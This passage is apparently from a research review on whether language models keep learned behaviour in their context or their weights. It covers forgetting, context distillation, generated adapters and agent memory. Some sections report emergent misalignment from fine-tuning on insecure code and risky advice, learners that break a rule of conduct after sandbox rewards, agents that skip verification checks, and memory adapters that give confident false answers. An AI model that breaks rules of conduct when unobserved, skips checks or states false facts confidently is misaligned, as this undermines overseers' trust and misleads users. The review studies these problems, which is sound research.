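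Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. In a simulation by the same group, it began to erase old knowledge when the new target was far from anything the model already did. In another, where the starting policy had a single peak instead of several, the simulated supervised method forgot slightly less than reinforcement learning did. The experiments with real language models went up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how strongly the pattern holds in the largest current systems.

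All of these models answered without their training history in the prompt, so the gains show that new learning can persist after the prompt is cleared. The losses show how later training affects existing abilities, and they make it plausible that a newly trained preference for B would last longer if the next round of training were on-policy. Testing that would require training the preference, then measuring it after the next round.

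### Suppressed or erased

A model that stops showing a behaviour after further training may still have most of the internal features needed to produce it. The behaviour is suppressed if the model rarely produces it but still has those features, and erased if the features are gone too.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training small transformers on an artificial language. Its grammar gave several interchangeable ways to express each symbol. After the models had learned the whole grammar, the researchers fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those options.

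They then measured how often the model used the missing options when it generated text. They also compared the model's internal activations when a missing option replaced an equivalent one that remained in use. In this comparison, a score near 1 meant that the model still represented the two as the same symbol.

Soon the models almost never used the missing options, but the score stayed near 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Meanwhile, the models could still use a missing option when it appeared in their input. Someone who looked only at the generated text would have concluded far too early that the models had forgotten half of the grammar.

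The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, η. The time to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, while the time to lose the internal features was proportional to 1/η². If this pattern held over a wide enough range, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make suppressing the behaviour take ten times as long and losing the features a hundred times as long.

Luo and colleagues explain this by separating the consistent part of each update from the random part. The consistent part pushes the model away from the missing options and quickly changes its output. The random part, which comes from differences between batches of training data, slowly moves the weights until the old features deteriorate. When the researchers changed the training to stop lowering the probability of options that were already unlikely, the features deteriorated just as quickly. A penalty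 for moving away from the original weights could preserve the features.

The researchers repeated the test with a transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It largely stopped writing French well before 100 updates, but its internal response to French began to deteriorate only after about 100. Until then, it recovered French at once when French returned to the training data. The result was similar with English and Turkish. In two larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal response outlasted the output only in some cases. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

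In the researchers' tests, the models avoided French even with no English-only examples in their prompts, so the avoidance came from their weights. They still had most of their ability to write French. Similarly, if the model in the button game returned to choosing B 50% of the time after further training, that would be weak evidence that its weights had lost everything they had learned about B.

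### Reversing a misalignment put in by fine-tuning

In a 2025 study of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. These results are better evidence of a persistent disposition than the prompt experiments described earlier, because the effect was broad and appeared without the training examples in the prompt.

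*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a change responds to further training. The researchers trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 pairs of safe and risky answers to financial questions. One training sequence went from risky answers to safe ones and back, and the other went from safe to risky and back. During training, they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

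Training on risky advice made the model give misaligned answers, as in earlier work. Training on about 40 safe examples then seemed to remove most of the effect. In the sequence that returned to risky advice, the model stayed aligned, so a very small amount of safe training appeared to have given lasting protection.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They observed similar trends with medical advice. The original comparison had changed both the safety of the advice and the style of the training text, so it could not show that safety alone caused the recovery.

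Internal measurements did not show whether the misalignment had disappeared or was only suppressed. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. Rao and colleagues found such a turn in the first phase of training, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and later phases showed no consistent pattern.

Fine-tuning on risky advice changed the model's answers even with no examples in the prompt, so these results do not show that fine-tuned emergent misalignment is unreal. However, whether it persists through later training can depend on something as superficial as answer length. The experiments used only one base model, and others may recover or relapse differently.

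### Replay and later training

One way to protect an old tendency is replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier training into later updates. In the toy model with buttons and levers, replaying some lever rounds would push the third weight down while training on buttons pushed the shared weight up.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied this with simple learners that choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In some situations in the first phase, people always rewarded following the rule. In the second phase, a "sandbox" rewarded only finishing the task.

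Their idealised learner keeps a count of every reward. It starts with one imaginary reward for each action, so its probability of breaking the rule is:

(1 + n) / (2 + n_H + n)

Here n_H is the number of times the model has met the situation in the first phase, and n is the number of times it has done so in the sandbox. With n_H = 100, the probability starts at about 1%, then reaches 11% after 12 sandbox exposures and 50% after 100. More experience in the first phase therefore delays a complete reversal proportionally, but violations can begin much sooner. If an evaluator checks one decision at each exposure, at least one violation is more likely than not by the twelfth.

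A learner that gives more weight to recent rewards loses an earlier tendency much more easily. If each reward moves its behaviour a tenth of the way toward the rewarded action, seven exposures to the sandbox are enough to reverse its preference, however long the first phase lasted.

The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict which action would earn a reward. With full replay, each update drew examples from the network's whole history, while without replay it used only the newest observation. Both versions received the same number of updates per observation and about 139 observations of each situation before the sandbox began.

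The network with full replay broke the rule with probability 0.12 after 21 sandbox exposures per situation, while the network without replay broke it with probability above 0.97 after only 3.5 exposures per situation. These networks received no history as input, so their initial rule-following was in the weights, and the experiment tests how well that behavior survived further training.

Replay makes it harder to say where the tendency is kept. The stored examples are outside the network, but they are not an external memory in the sense used so far, because they affect behaviour by changing the weights again and never enter a prompt. The network with replay probably resisted the sandbox partly because it continued to train on the old examples, and its weights alone might not have given the same protection. If a developer kept the weights but lost the stored data, the next round of training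 could remove the tendency much faster.

Replay also preserves tendencies that a developer would want to remove. When the sandbox came first, with about 14 exposures per situation, the network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 further rounds with human rewards. The network without replay fell below that level within about 30 rounds. Brennan and colleagues caution that results from these small networks do not establish how deployed language models would behave, and they propose a similar experiment for a language model.

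## Moving behaviour from the context into the weights

Context distillation takes behaviour that a model shows when it has a history in its context, and changes the weights until the model behaves the same way without that history. The weight updates described so far instead trained a model on rewards, a text or a fixed set of answers.

### How context distillation works

The method uses two copies of a model, a teacher that has the context and a student that doesn't. Suppose the log of the button game raises the probability of B from 50% to 80%. Distillation then goes as follows:

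1. The teacher receives the question with the log. Its weights stay fixed.
2. The student receives the question alone.
3. Training software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each answer.
4. The software changes the student's weights to reduce the difference.
5. After many such updates, on many questions, the developer deletes the log and keeps the student.

The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence introduced earlier, which is zero when the two distributions match. With π_T for the teacher and π_θ for the student, training minimises:

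L(θ) = average over q of KL(π_T(· | q, c) ‖ π_θ(· | q))

The dot stands for all possible answers. The context c appears only on the teacher's side.

In the button game, the teacher chooses B 80% of the time and the student 50%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Suppose the student is the one-number model from the previous section. The gradient with respect to z is then the student's probability of B minus the teacher's, which is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. One gradient step with a learning rate of 2 moves z from 0 to 0.6, which raises the student's probability of B to 65% and lowers the divergence to about 0.06.

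Further updates bring the student closer to 80%, where the gradient is zero. Training on rewards would have continued towards 100%. Distillation copies the teacher's preference for B at the same strength, whether or not B really gives more reward, so a misleading log would give the student a mistaken preference. With the log deleted, the retention fraction is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and explained how it differs from fine-tuning on the context itself. Fine-tuning makes the text of the context more likely, whereas distillation trains the model to respond as it would with that text in its context. For example, a model that has the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not immediately predict 64, although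 it picks up the pattern if someone continues the sequence.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" describes distilling a prompt of fourteen conversations, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, into models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. People who compared the two versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something.

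Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In one experiment, the teacher received a description of a task with examples, and the student received only the input. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, the student's score rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The retention fraction was therefore 25.7/34.4, or about 0.75. In another experiment, the teacher worked through eight-digit additions step by step, and the student learned to give the final answer without writing out the steps.

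### Whose answers the student learns from

An answer has many tokens, so the software computes a divergence at each token, given the ones before it. Either copy of the model, teacher or student, can write those earlier tokens. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to predict them. The student is therefore never trained to continue from its own mistakes, though it will have to in use.

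In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student generate the answer without the context. The teacher, given the context and the same answer, then computes its own probabilities for every token. If the student gives a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher, training lowers the student's probability for that token. The method also reverses the divergence, from KL(teacher‖student) to KL(student‖teacher).

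Both directions of the KL divergence are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters only when it can't. Suppose there are three buttons, where B and C give a reward and A doesn't, and the teacher chooses B and C 49.5% of the time each and A 1%. A limited student must either choose all three equally or choose B 98% of the time and the others 1% each. KL(teacher‖student) is 0.36 for the even student and 1.59 for the one that favours B, so off-policy training would select the even student, which presses A a third of the time. KL(student‖teacher) is 0.91 for the even student and 0.63 for the other, so on-policy training would select the student that favours B. That student would rarely press A, but it would also lose most of the teacher's tendency to choose C.

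Ye and colleagues tested the method on lessons that a model had written about its own earlier attempts, without seeing the correct answers. The tasks were mathematics and two text games, Frozen Lake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) and Sokoban (pushing a box to a target). The researchers chose the set of lessons that helped most on separate problems and distilled it. The table shows the percentage of problems solved or games won.

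| Task and model | No lessons | Lessons in context | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

Both students did better without the lessons than the original model did with them. For on-policy distillation on Sokoban, the retention fraction is (53.9 − 9.4) / (48.4 − 9.4), or about 1.14. Ye and colleagues point out that the student also practised on training problems that the original model had never received. So a fraction above 1 is not evidence that the lessons work better in the weights than in the context.

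The advantage of on-policy training was less certain when the researchers picked the lessons at random. On Frozen Lake, on-policy distillation then scored 26.5% and off-policy distillation 22.9%, but these scores varied by 6.4 and 4.0 points between sets of lessons. On-policy students also forgot less. When the researchers distilled a safety prompt, the on-policy student scored about 4 points higher on medical questions than the off-policy student. This fits the earlier evidence that training a model on its own answers protects its other abilities.

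The comparison changed both the source of the answers and the direction of the divergence. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which both kinds of training used the same objective and differed only in the source of the answers. On a task built from Wikipedia, off-policy training improved faster than on-policy training at first but levelled off at a lower performance. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter even when the objective is the same.

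Distillation also depends on a stable teacher and a useful context. On Sokoban, the student won 53.9% of games with a frozen teacher but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's. In mathematics, putting lessons drawn from earlier attempts in the context raised accuracy from 75.1% to 77.4%. Using complete records of such attempts instead lowered it to 70.5%, so a student that faithfully copied a teacher with those records would have become worse.

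### Generating the weights directly

Ordinary distillation requires a new training run for every context. If a model had to absorb a new document each hour, someone would have to produce questions about each document and train the model on them. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) replaces these runs with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network.

A frozen language model processes the document, and a hypernetwork turns the model's activations at each layer into two small matrices. The product of these matrices is an adapter, which is added to the model's MLP weights. The document can then be removed from the prompt.

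The hypernetwork learns to do this from about 3.2 million texts with questions about them. For each text c, the teacher is the frozen model with c in its context, and the student is the same model with the generated adapter H_φ(c). Training minimises:

average over c and q of KL(π_θ(· | q, c) ‖ π_{θ+H_φ(c)}(· | q))

The objective is the same as in ordinary distillation, but the updates change φ, the weights of the hypernetwork, instead of θ. Once trained, the hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a new text in a single pass, without further training. It divides a long document into parts, generates an adapter for each and joins the adapters.

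Charakorn and colleagues first hid a four-digit number in a long distracting text. They had trained this version of the hypernetwork on texts of at most 256 tokens, but it almost always stored the number correctly from texts of up to about 40,000 tokens. The underlying model, a small version of Gemma, can read only about 8,000 tokens at once.

They then tested a more general version on questions about real documents. On SQuAD, where answers come from short passages, the model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got by reading the passage. Generating the adapter took less than a second. In a smaller test on 100 of these questions, the adapter reached 87% of the reading score. Ordinary distillation with 100 generated practice questions per passage reached 65% and took more than ten minutes per passage. On longer documents, the adapter reached about 86% of the reading score on one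 benchmark, but only 48% and 53% on two others.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer generator that produces the weights for all layers together so that they can be coordinated. It outperformed earlier generators on questions about documents, but a model with the document in its context did better.

A collection of such adapters resembles an external memory in that software must store a separate adapter for each document and load the right one for each question. If the software loads none, the original model produces the answer.

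### When the original context comes back

Leaving a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every conversation) in place after distilling it into the weights can make a model less accurate, even though the model already behaves as the prompt asks. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, then tested each student model with and without the original context. In 8 of the 14, restoring the context lowered accuracy, and the student got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the context.

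The one-number model shows how this can happen. Suppose the log adds 1.39 to the log-odds of B, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%. Distillation raises z itself to 1.39, so the student chooses B 80% of the time without the log. If someone puts the log back and it still adds 1.39, the same evidence counts twice, so the log-odds become 2.77 and the probability of B rises to 94%.

The training did not prevent this, because the objective contains π_θ(· | q) but not π_θ(· | q, c). The same weights produce both distributions, so each update can also change how the student responds to the context. In a real model, that change might go in any direction.

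The proposed remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the objective:

L(θ) + β · KL(π_θ(· | q) ‖ π_θ(· | q, c))

Each update holds the student's answer without the context fixed and moves only its answer with the context towards it. The weight β was 0.5 in most experiments. If this second divergence averages D, restoring the context can change the chance of a correct answer by at most √(D/2) on average. With D = 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points.

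The table shows four of the 14 combinations, with accuracy or win rate in percent. "Medical" is a set of multiple-choice questions. In two rows, the student model is smaller than its 4-billion-parameter teacher.

| Student and task | Standard, no context | Standard, context restored | Anchored, no context | Anchored, context restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 74.8 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
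| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 63.8 | 52.6 | 69.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0 | 32.8 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 73.4 | 86.5 | 74.5 | 70.1 |

Wang and colleagues also measured harm, the share of correct answers that became wrong once the context returned. Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%.

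The harm figures for the games need some caution because the researchers played each game only once with the context and once without, choosing moves partly at random. A student could therefore win one attempt and lose the other by chance. With the context, Qwen3-4B lost 41.2% of the Frozen Lake games it had won without it. But it lost 47.4% of all games with the context, so a high figure would have been likely even if the two results were unrelated. The fall in its overall win rate is better evidence, and so are the medical results, which involved no random sampling. Every experiment used a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

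The last row of the table shows a drawback of anchoring. After standard distillation, that student still gained 13 points from having the context, so it had not absorbed everything useful. Anchoring tied its behaviour to the weaker version and removed this gain. Training the student to match the teacher both with and without the context might avoid the problem, but in a test on the medical questions, the student learned more slowly this way and its accuracy with the context fell sharply at first.

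Restoring a context does not always harm performance. On two sets of long documents, Charakorn and colleagues found that the model with a generated adapter did slightly better when its prompt also included the document. A distilled model therefore has to be tested both with and without its old context.

### Whether the same information generalises alike

A model can draw different conclusions from the same facts depending on whether they are in its context or its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of invented facts, either by fine-tuning it on them or by putting all or a large part of the set in the prompt. They then asked questions whose answers followed from the facts but did not appear in them.

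One test asked the model to reverse facts it had been given. For example, the data stated that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the question named the film and asked for its director. With the facts in its context, the model answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the facts instead, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The fine-tuned model preferred names that had appeared at the end of sentences in training, whatever the question was.

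The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a large invented system of 110 categories with shared properties. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. Putting the facts in the context still gave a moderate advantage on reversals and two-step deductions, but almost none when the training data gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

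Lampinen and colleagues then used a model's ability to reason in context to improve the training data. They put the facts in the prompt, asked the model to write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set greatly improved the results and in many cases did better than having the original facts in the context. The original facts already implied everything the model added, but fine-tuning on them alone had not made those implications available.

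Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They tested 18 open models with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters. The models had to learn an artificial grammar from example strings, such as sequences of digits, without instructions. Each model was scored on the extent to which it gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with one error, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect.

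With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the context, the averages for different model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning was better for most models when the test strings came from the same grammar as the examples, although a few models did nearly as well in context. On altered grammars, with one to five rules changed, fine-tuning and in-context learning performed about equally, and both did well only on the grammar closest to the original.

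The two studies test different kinds of generalisation. A reversed fact follows logically from the original, so a large model that has already learned how relations work can derive it when the original fact is in its context. Learning a grammar means picking up statistical regularities from many examples, and repeated weight updates are well suited to that. Strings produced by the original grammar give neither method information about how the rules of a changed grammar differ, so either method's success on the changed grammar depends on how much the two grammars overlap.

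The studies also used different models. Lampinen and colleagues used a large commercial model trained to follow instructions, while Ghosh and colleagues used smaller models without that training. In-context performance in the grammar task depended heavily on which symbols the strings contained and was worst with tokens the model had rarely encountered. Neither study supports a general ranking of the context and the weights. The results give developers some reason to keep facts in the context when a model needs to reason flexibly from a few of them, and to train the weights when it needs to master a regular pattern.

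### Answers, tendencies and the conditions for them

A distilled student that names B in the button game may have memorised the answer to one question. It may instead have learned a broader tendency to choose the second option, or to choose it only on the machine where that choice was rewarded. Asking "Which button?" cannot show which of these it learned.

Memorising the answer to one question is much easier than retaining a whole passage. Charakorn and colleagues tested a version of ordinary distillation that trained the model on the same question it would later be asked. It reached 98.8% of the score the model gets when it can read the passage, compared with 65% after training on 100 other questions about the same passage. A high score on the questions used for distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student has kept the rest of the context.

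The student keeps a tendency only if it is trained on a wide range of inputs. Askell and colleagues compared teacher and student on a large body of ordinary text, not just on requests to an assistant, and the distilled models then produced less toxic output on a separate benchmark. The training questions for the button game could include levers, switches and differently worded instructions, and the teacher would answer each one with the log in its context.

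Even with a broad set of questions, distillation can lose the condition under which a tendency should apply. Snell and colleagues tested this by assigning a number to each of four classification tasks. The teacher received the full instructions for a task, while the student received only its number and the text to classify. They then reassigned the numbers and distilled again to check whether the student had learned what each number meant.

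In one version, each number appeared in training only with the texts for its own task. The student classified 68% of texts correctly when given the right number. When given the number of a different task, it still performed the task that usually went with the text, and got 61% right. It had mostly learned to recognise the kind of text and was ignoring the number. In the other version, every number appeared with texts from all four tasks. Accuracy was 70% with the right number but fell to 16% with the wrong one, so only this mixed training had taught the student when to perform each task.

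Generated adapters can also lack such a condition. When Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and then asked questions about unrelated subjects, the model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 for the original model with that sentence in its prompt. Ordinary distillation of the same sentence did not lower the score, which was 0.211. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the stored text, because all its training questions were. They suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data so that the hypernetwork learns when an adapter should leave the model's answers unchanged.

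## The retention channels compared on the same experience

A fair comparison of retention channels gives one model the same experience each time and varies only where that experience is kept. Several studies from 2026 come close. Their results differ on which channel works best, and much of that difference comes from their tasks and training methods.

### Adapting during a series of tasks

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the context with the weights while an agent worked through related tasks. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 109 tasks in four environments:

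- 22 repairs to xarray, a Python library
- 21 file-management tasks in a set of simulated apps
- 22 measurements of temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory
- 44 repairs to faulty queries of a financial database

Tasks in the same environment share many features, such as the layout of the database, so experience with one can help with the next. The researchers ran the tasks in each environment in five random orders.

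The agent made 16 separate attempts at each new task, and its score was the share that succeeded. It could learn from those attempts only after they were scored. It then made one or two more rounds of attempts at the same task, which gave it further experience but did not count towards the score. Each score therefore reflects what the agent had gained from earlier tasks.

To test retention in context, the researchers kept full records of earlier attempts and placed them in the prompt before each new task, using up to about 76,000 tokens. The software did not search or summarise these records, so it could not leave out a relevant one that it had kept. The policy with the best average result kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones when the space was full.

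To test the weights, they trained an adapter after every round and kept it for the next task. They compared two training methods, GRPO and SDPO.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) works like the reward update in the button game, but on whole attempts. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward in its round. The researchers took four training steps on each round. During those steps, a limit called clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% or lower it by more than 20%. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the round.

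SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization) is a form of on-policy distillation. The teacher is a copy of the model that also receives a successful attempt from the same round or, if there is none, the feedback on the failed attempt. SDPO can therefore learn from a round in which every attempt failed, but it depends on how well the teacher uses the extra information.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the five orders. The last column gives the four environments equal weight.

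| Method | Code repairs | File tasks | Measurements | Database repairs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best context policy | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Best context policy with SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Best context policy with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

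The context raised the mean by 20.6 percentage points and GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Using both gave the highest mean, but the gain of 2.2 points over the context alone is uncertain because the two means have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. The benefit of GRPO was clearer under a policy that also kept failed attempts if they were the best in their round. Under that policy, GRPO raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved the result in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

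SDPO's weaker results do not show that its objective is worse, because the training also differed. For each task, the GRPO agents learned from 32 attempts in eight training steps, while the SDPO agents learned from 48 attempts in three. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they compared complete procedures, not objectives with equal computing budgets.

The context helped even when it could hold very little. In the code repairs, one policy admitted failed attempts and stopped adding records when the context was full. By the end of a series, the records covered only about 3 of the 21 earlier tasks, but the success rate still rose from 13.4% to 35.6%. All of the agents under this policy had run out of space by the fifth task. From the sixth task onward, those that also used GRPO succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the context alone. Weight updates may have let the agent keep learning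 after its context was full, though updates made before that point could also explain the difference.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

The agents finished sooner when their context included earlier attempts. They searched less code, opened the apps' documentation less often and looked around the laboratory less, which suggests they were reusing information from those attempts.

Agents that relied on the context also skipped checks that the current task needed. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a repair without running any query to test it. Agents trained with GRPO alone continued to query the database in more of their attempts. Among agents that combined GRPO with the context, querying fell at first, then recovered towards its original level as the series went on. In the other environments, the combined agents reran more tests after editing code, read data back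 more often after changing it, and inspected substances more often during an experiment. They still made few of the lookups that their records had made unnecessary.

In one file-environment task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. The agent with the context alone asked each of three roommates for $31.25 in one attempt, then submitted. With both the context and GRPO, the agent in one attempt calculated the right share, $29.75, and checked all three requests before submitting. Across 16 attempts, the agent with the context alone checked its work at the end 6.2% of the time and succeeded 10 times. The agent with both checked 43.8% of the time and succeeded every time.

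A check doesn't guarantee success. On the last database task in one of the series, agents without adaptation and agents with GRPO alone ran a query in every attempt, yet all failed because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task didn't specify. The researchers did not run a version that forced or prevented checks, so they cannot say how much of GRPO's benefit came from restoring checks.

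They suggest that GRPO discourages harmful shortcuts because an attempt that fails after skipping a check earns a lower reward. SDPO may correct such shortcuts less well. A teacher with a successful attempt in its context may give further investigation a low probability, and training would then push the student to skip it, even though the student doesn't have that attempt in its own context.

### The combined agent without its records

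The scores so far measure adaptation while the experience is still available. In a smaller test, Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much adaptation remained when they removed part of that experience. They took the final agents from one task order, trained with GRPO and the context together, and stopped all further learning. They then ran each agent with both its adapter and its records, with the adapter alone, and with the records alone.

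On the code repairs, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both its adapter and its records, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the records alone. The unadapted model scored 13.4% in the original series. With that score as the baseline, the retention fraction after removing the records is (32.1 − 13.4) / (43.8 − 13.4), or about 0.6, so the weights had kept a substantial part of the improvement.

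The adapter alone also did better than the unadapted model on measurements and database repairs, but it did worse on the file tasks. One possible reason is that the researchers had trained these adapters with the records in the prompt, so the adapters never had to work without them during training. Distilled models can have the reverse problem and get worse when their old context returns.

These figures come from one adapted agent per environment and context policy, tested on tasks it had already practised, so they may partly reflect memorised solutions. In new environments, the adapters helped in some cases and did harm in others. Records from other environments also had mixed effects. They improved code repairs, whichever of the other three environments they came from, but made the agents worse at file tasks. The test shows that some learning survived the removal of the context, but not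 that it carried over reliably to unfamiliar situations.

### Remembering facts about a user

Facts about a person are a different kind of experience from ways of carrying out a task. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared storing such facts in weights with storing them as text. The comparison used HaluMem, a benchmark of long dialogue histories, and covered eight users with more than 100 sessions each. After every session, the model answered questions about what the user had told it, including facts that had changed, and about details the user had never given.

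For the weight memory, the researchers trained a separate adapter for each user with on-policy distillation and continued training it after each session. The teacher could read the facts from the latest session and some earlier ones. At test time, the prompt contained neither the dialogue nor any notes, so the answers measure what the weights had kept.

The adapters scored 59.9% on 1,438 questions asked as soon as the answers became available. A system that retrieved a few relevant facts scored 47.8%. Filling the context with extracted facts gave 51.9%, and putting the raw dialogue there gave 51.3%. The adapters beat retrieval for all eight users, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.4 to 14.8 percentage points for the overall advantage.

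Ordinary supervised training on the same data scored 36.9%, lower than any of the text methods. Weight updates therefore ranked first only when the model was trained by distillation. The choice of training method mattered less in a larger model. With 27 billion parameters, supervised training reached 58.3%, distillation 62.6% and extracted facts in the context 61.4%.

The same questions gave different results later on. Fang and colleagues repeated them after further sessions, with these percentages correct:

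| Sessions since the question was first asked | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained by distillation | 59.9 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 33.6 | 32.4 |
| Retrieval | 47.8 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| Adapter checked against text | 66.1 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 48.4 |

Retrieval was already ahead at 20 sessions, so it must have overtaken the adapters earlier. The adapters lost the most accuracy in the first 20 sessions and much less afterwards. Fewer questions were available at greater ages, with only 364 after 80 sessions, because the researchers could not repeat a question 80 sessions later if it first arose near the end of the history. Some of the change along each row may come from this difference in the mix of questions. Comparisons within each column are more reliable because all the systems answered the same questions.

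Accuracy fell more suddenly when the history was placed in the context. With the raw dialogue, it had collapsed by 40 sessions, once the relevant text no longer fit, but with the shorter extracted facts it held up until about 60.

In the combined system, shown in the last row of the table, the adapter answers first, and the base model compares that answer with the text records. If the records don't support the answer, the base model answers again from what it retrieves. The combined system did better than either memory alone at every age. However, on questions that contradicted a recorded fact, its accuracy was 66.1%, lower than the adapter's 76.0%.

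### A habit that outlasted the facts

Some HaluMem questions are about something the user never mentioned, such as a salary, and the right response is to say that the information is missing. The adapters answered 81.7% of these questions correctly at first and 88.1% after 100 sessions. Over the same period, accuracy fell to zero from 24.1% on questions that combined several facts and from 44.1% on questions that applied a fact to a new case.

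The adapters still declined certain questions, but they did not always decline when they had forgotten the answer. Between 0 and 80 sessions, false answers rose from 33.0% to 54.7% of all responses, while the share judged to omit the answer rose only from 7.1% to 12.9%. Such a model might correctly say it was never told a user's salary and then confidently give the wrong address for that user.

The habit came from training examples in which the correct answer was a refusal. In a separate test, the researchers left those examples out, and accuracy on questions about missing information fell from 88% to less than 4%.

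The researchers generated new refusal examples from every session, so training repeated the habit of declining long after it had stopped covering most individual facts. Declining also suits many questions, whereas each fact needs its own answer. The result therefore doesn't show that weights generally preserve habits better than facts. A fair test of durability would stop training the habit and the facts at the same time and then measure both.

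Repeating old facts in training also has a drawback when those facts can change. When Fang and colleagues replayed old answers during training, accuracy after 100 sessions rose from 27% to 32%, but the model became much worse at questions about updated facts. If a user had moved house, for example, replay could teach the model the old address again.

### A robot arm with and without its lessons

Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, compared the channels by having a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that accepts images direct a simulated robot arm to within 5 centimetres of a cube. The teacher was this model with an external memory of lessons from its own attempts, each lesson stored with an image of the scene. Tu trained four adapters on the teacher's attempts and ran 100 test episodes in each condition.

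Tu preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and main tests before training began. The main test of weight memory compared an adapter trained on the teacher's actions alone with one trained on the actions, the teacher's reasoning and the gist of the retrieved lessons. Without the external memory, the first adapter succeeded in 25 episodes and the second in 26, a difference of 1 percentage point.

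This result is weak evidence against weight memory. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −11 to +13 points, and the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 10-point difference, which Tu had set as the smallest of interest. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that training had put the memory into the weights, but did not claim to have refuted it. The control adapter had also learned from actions the teacher chose with its memory available, so the memory could have influenced both adapters through those actions. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of adding reasoning and lesson text to the training.

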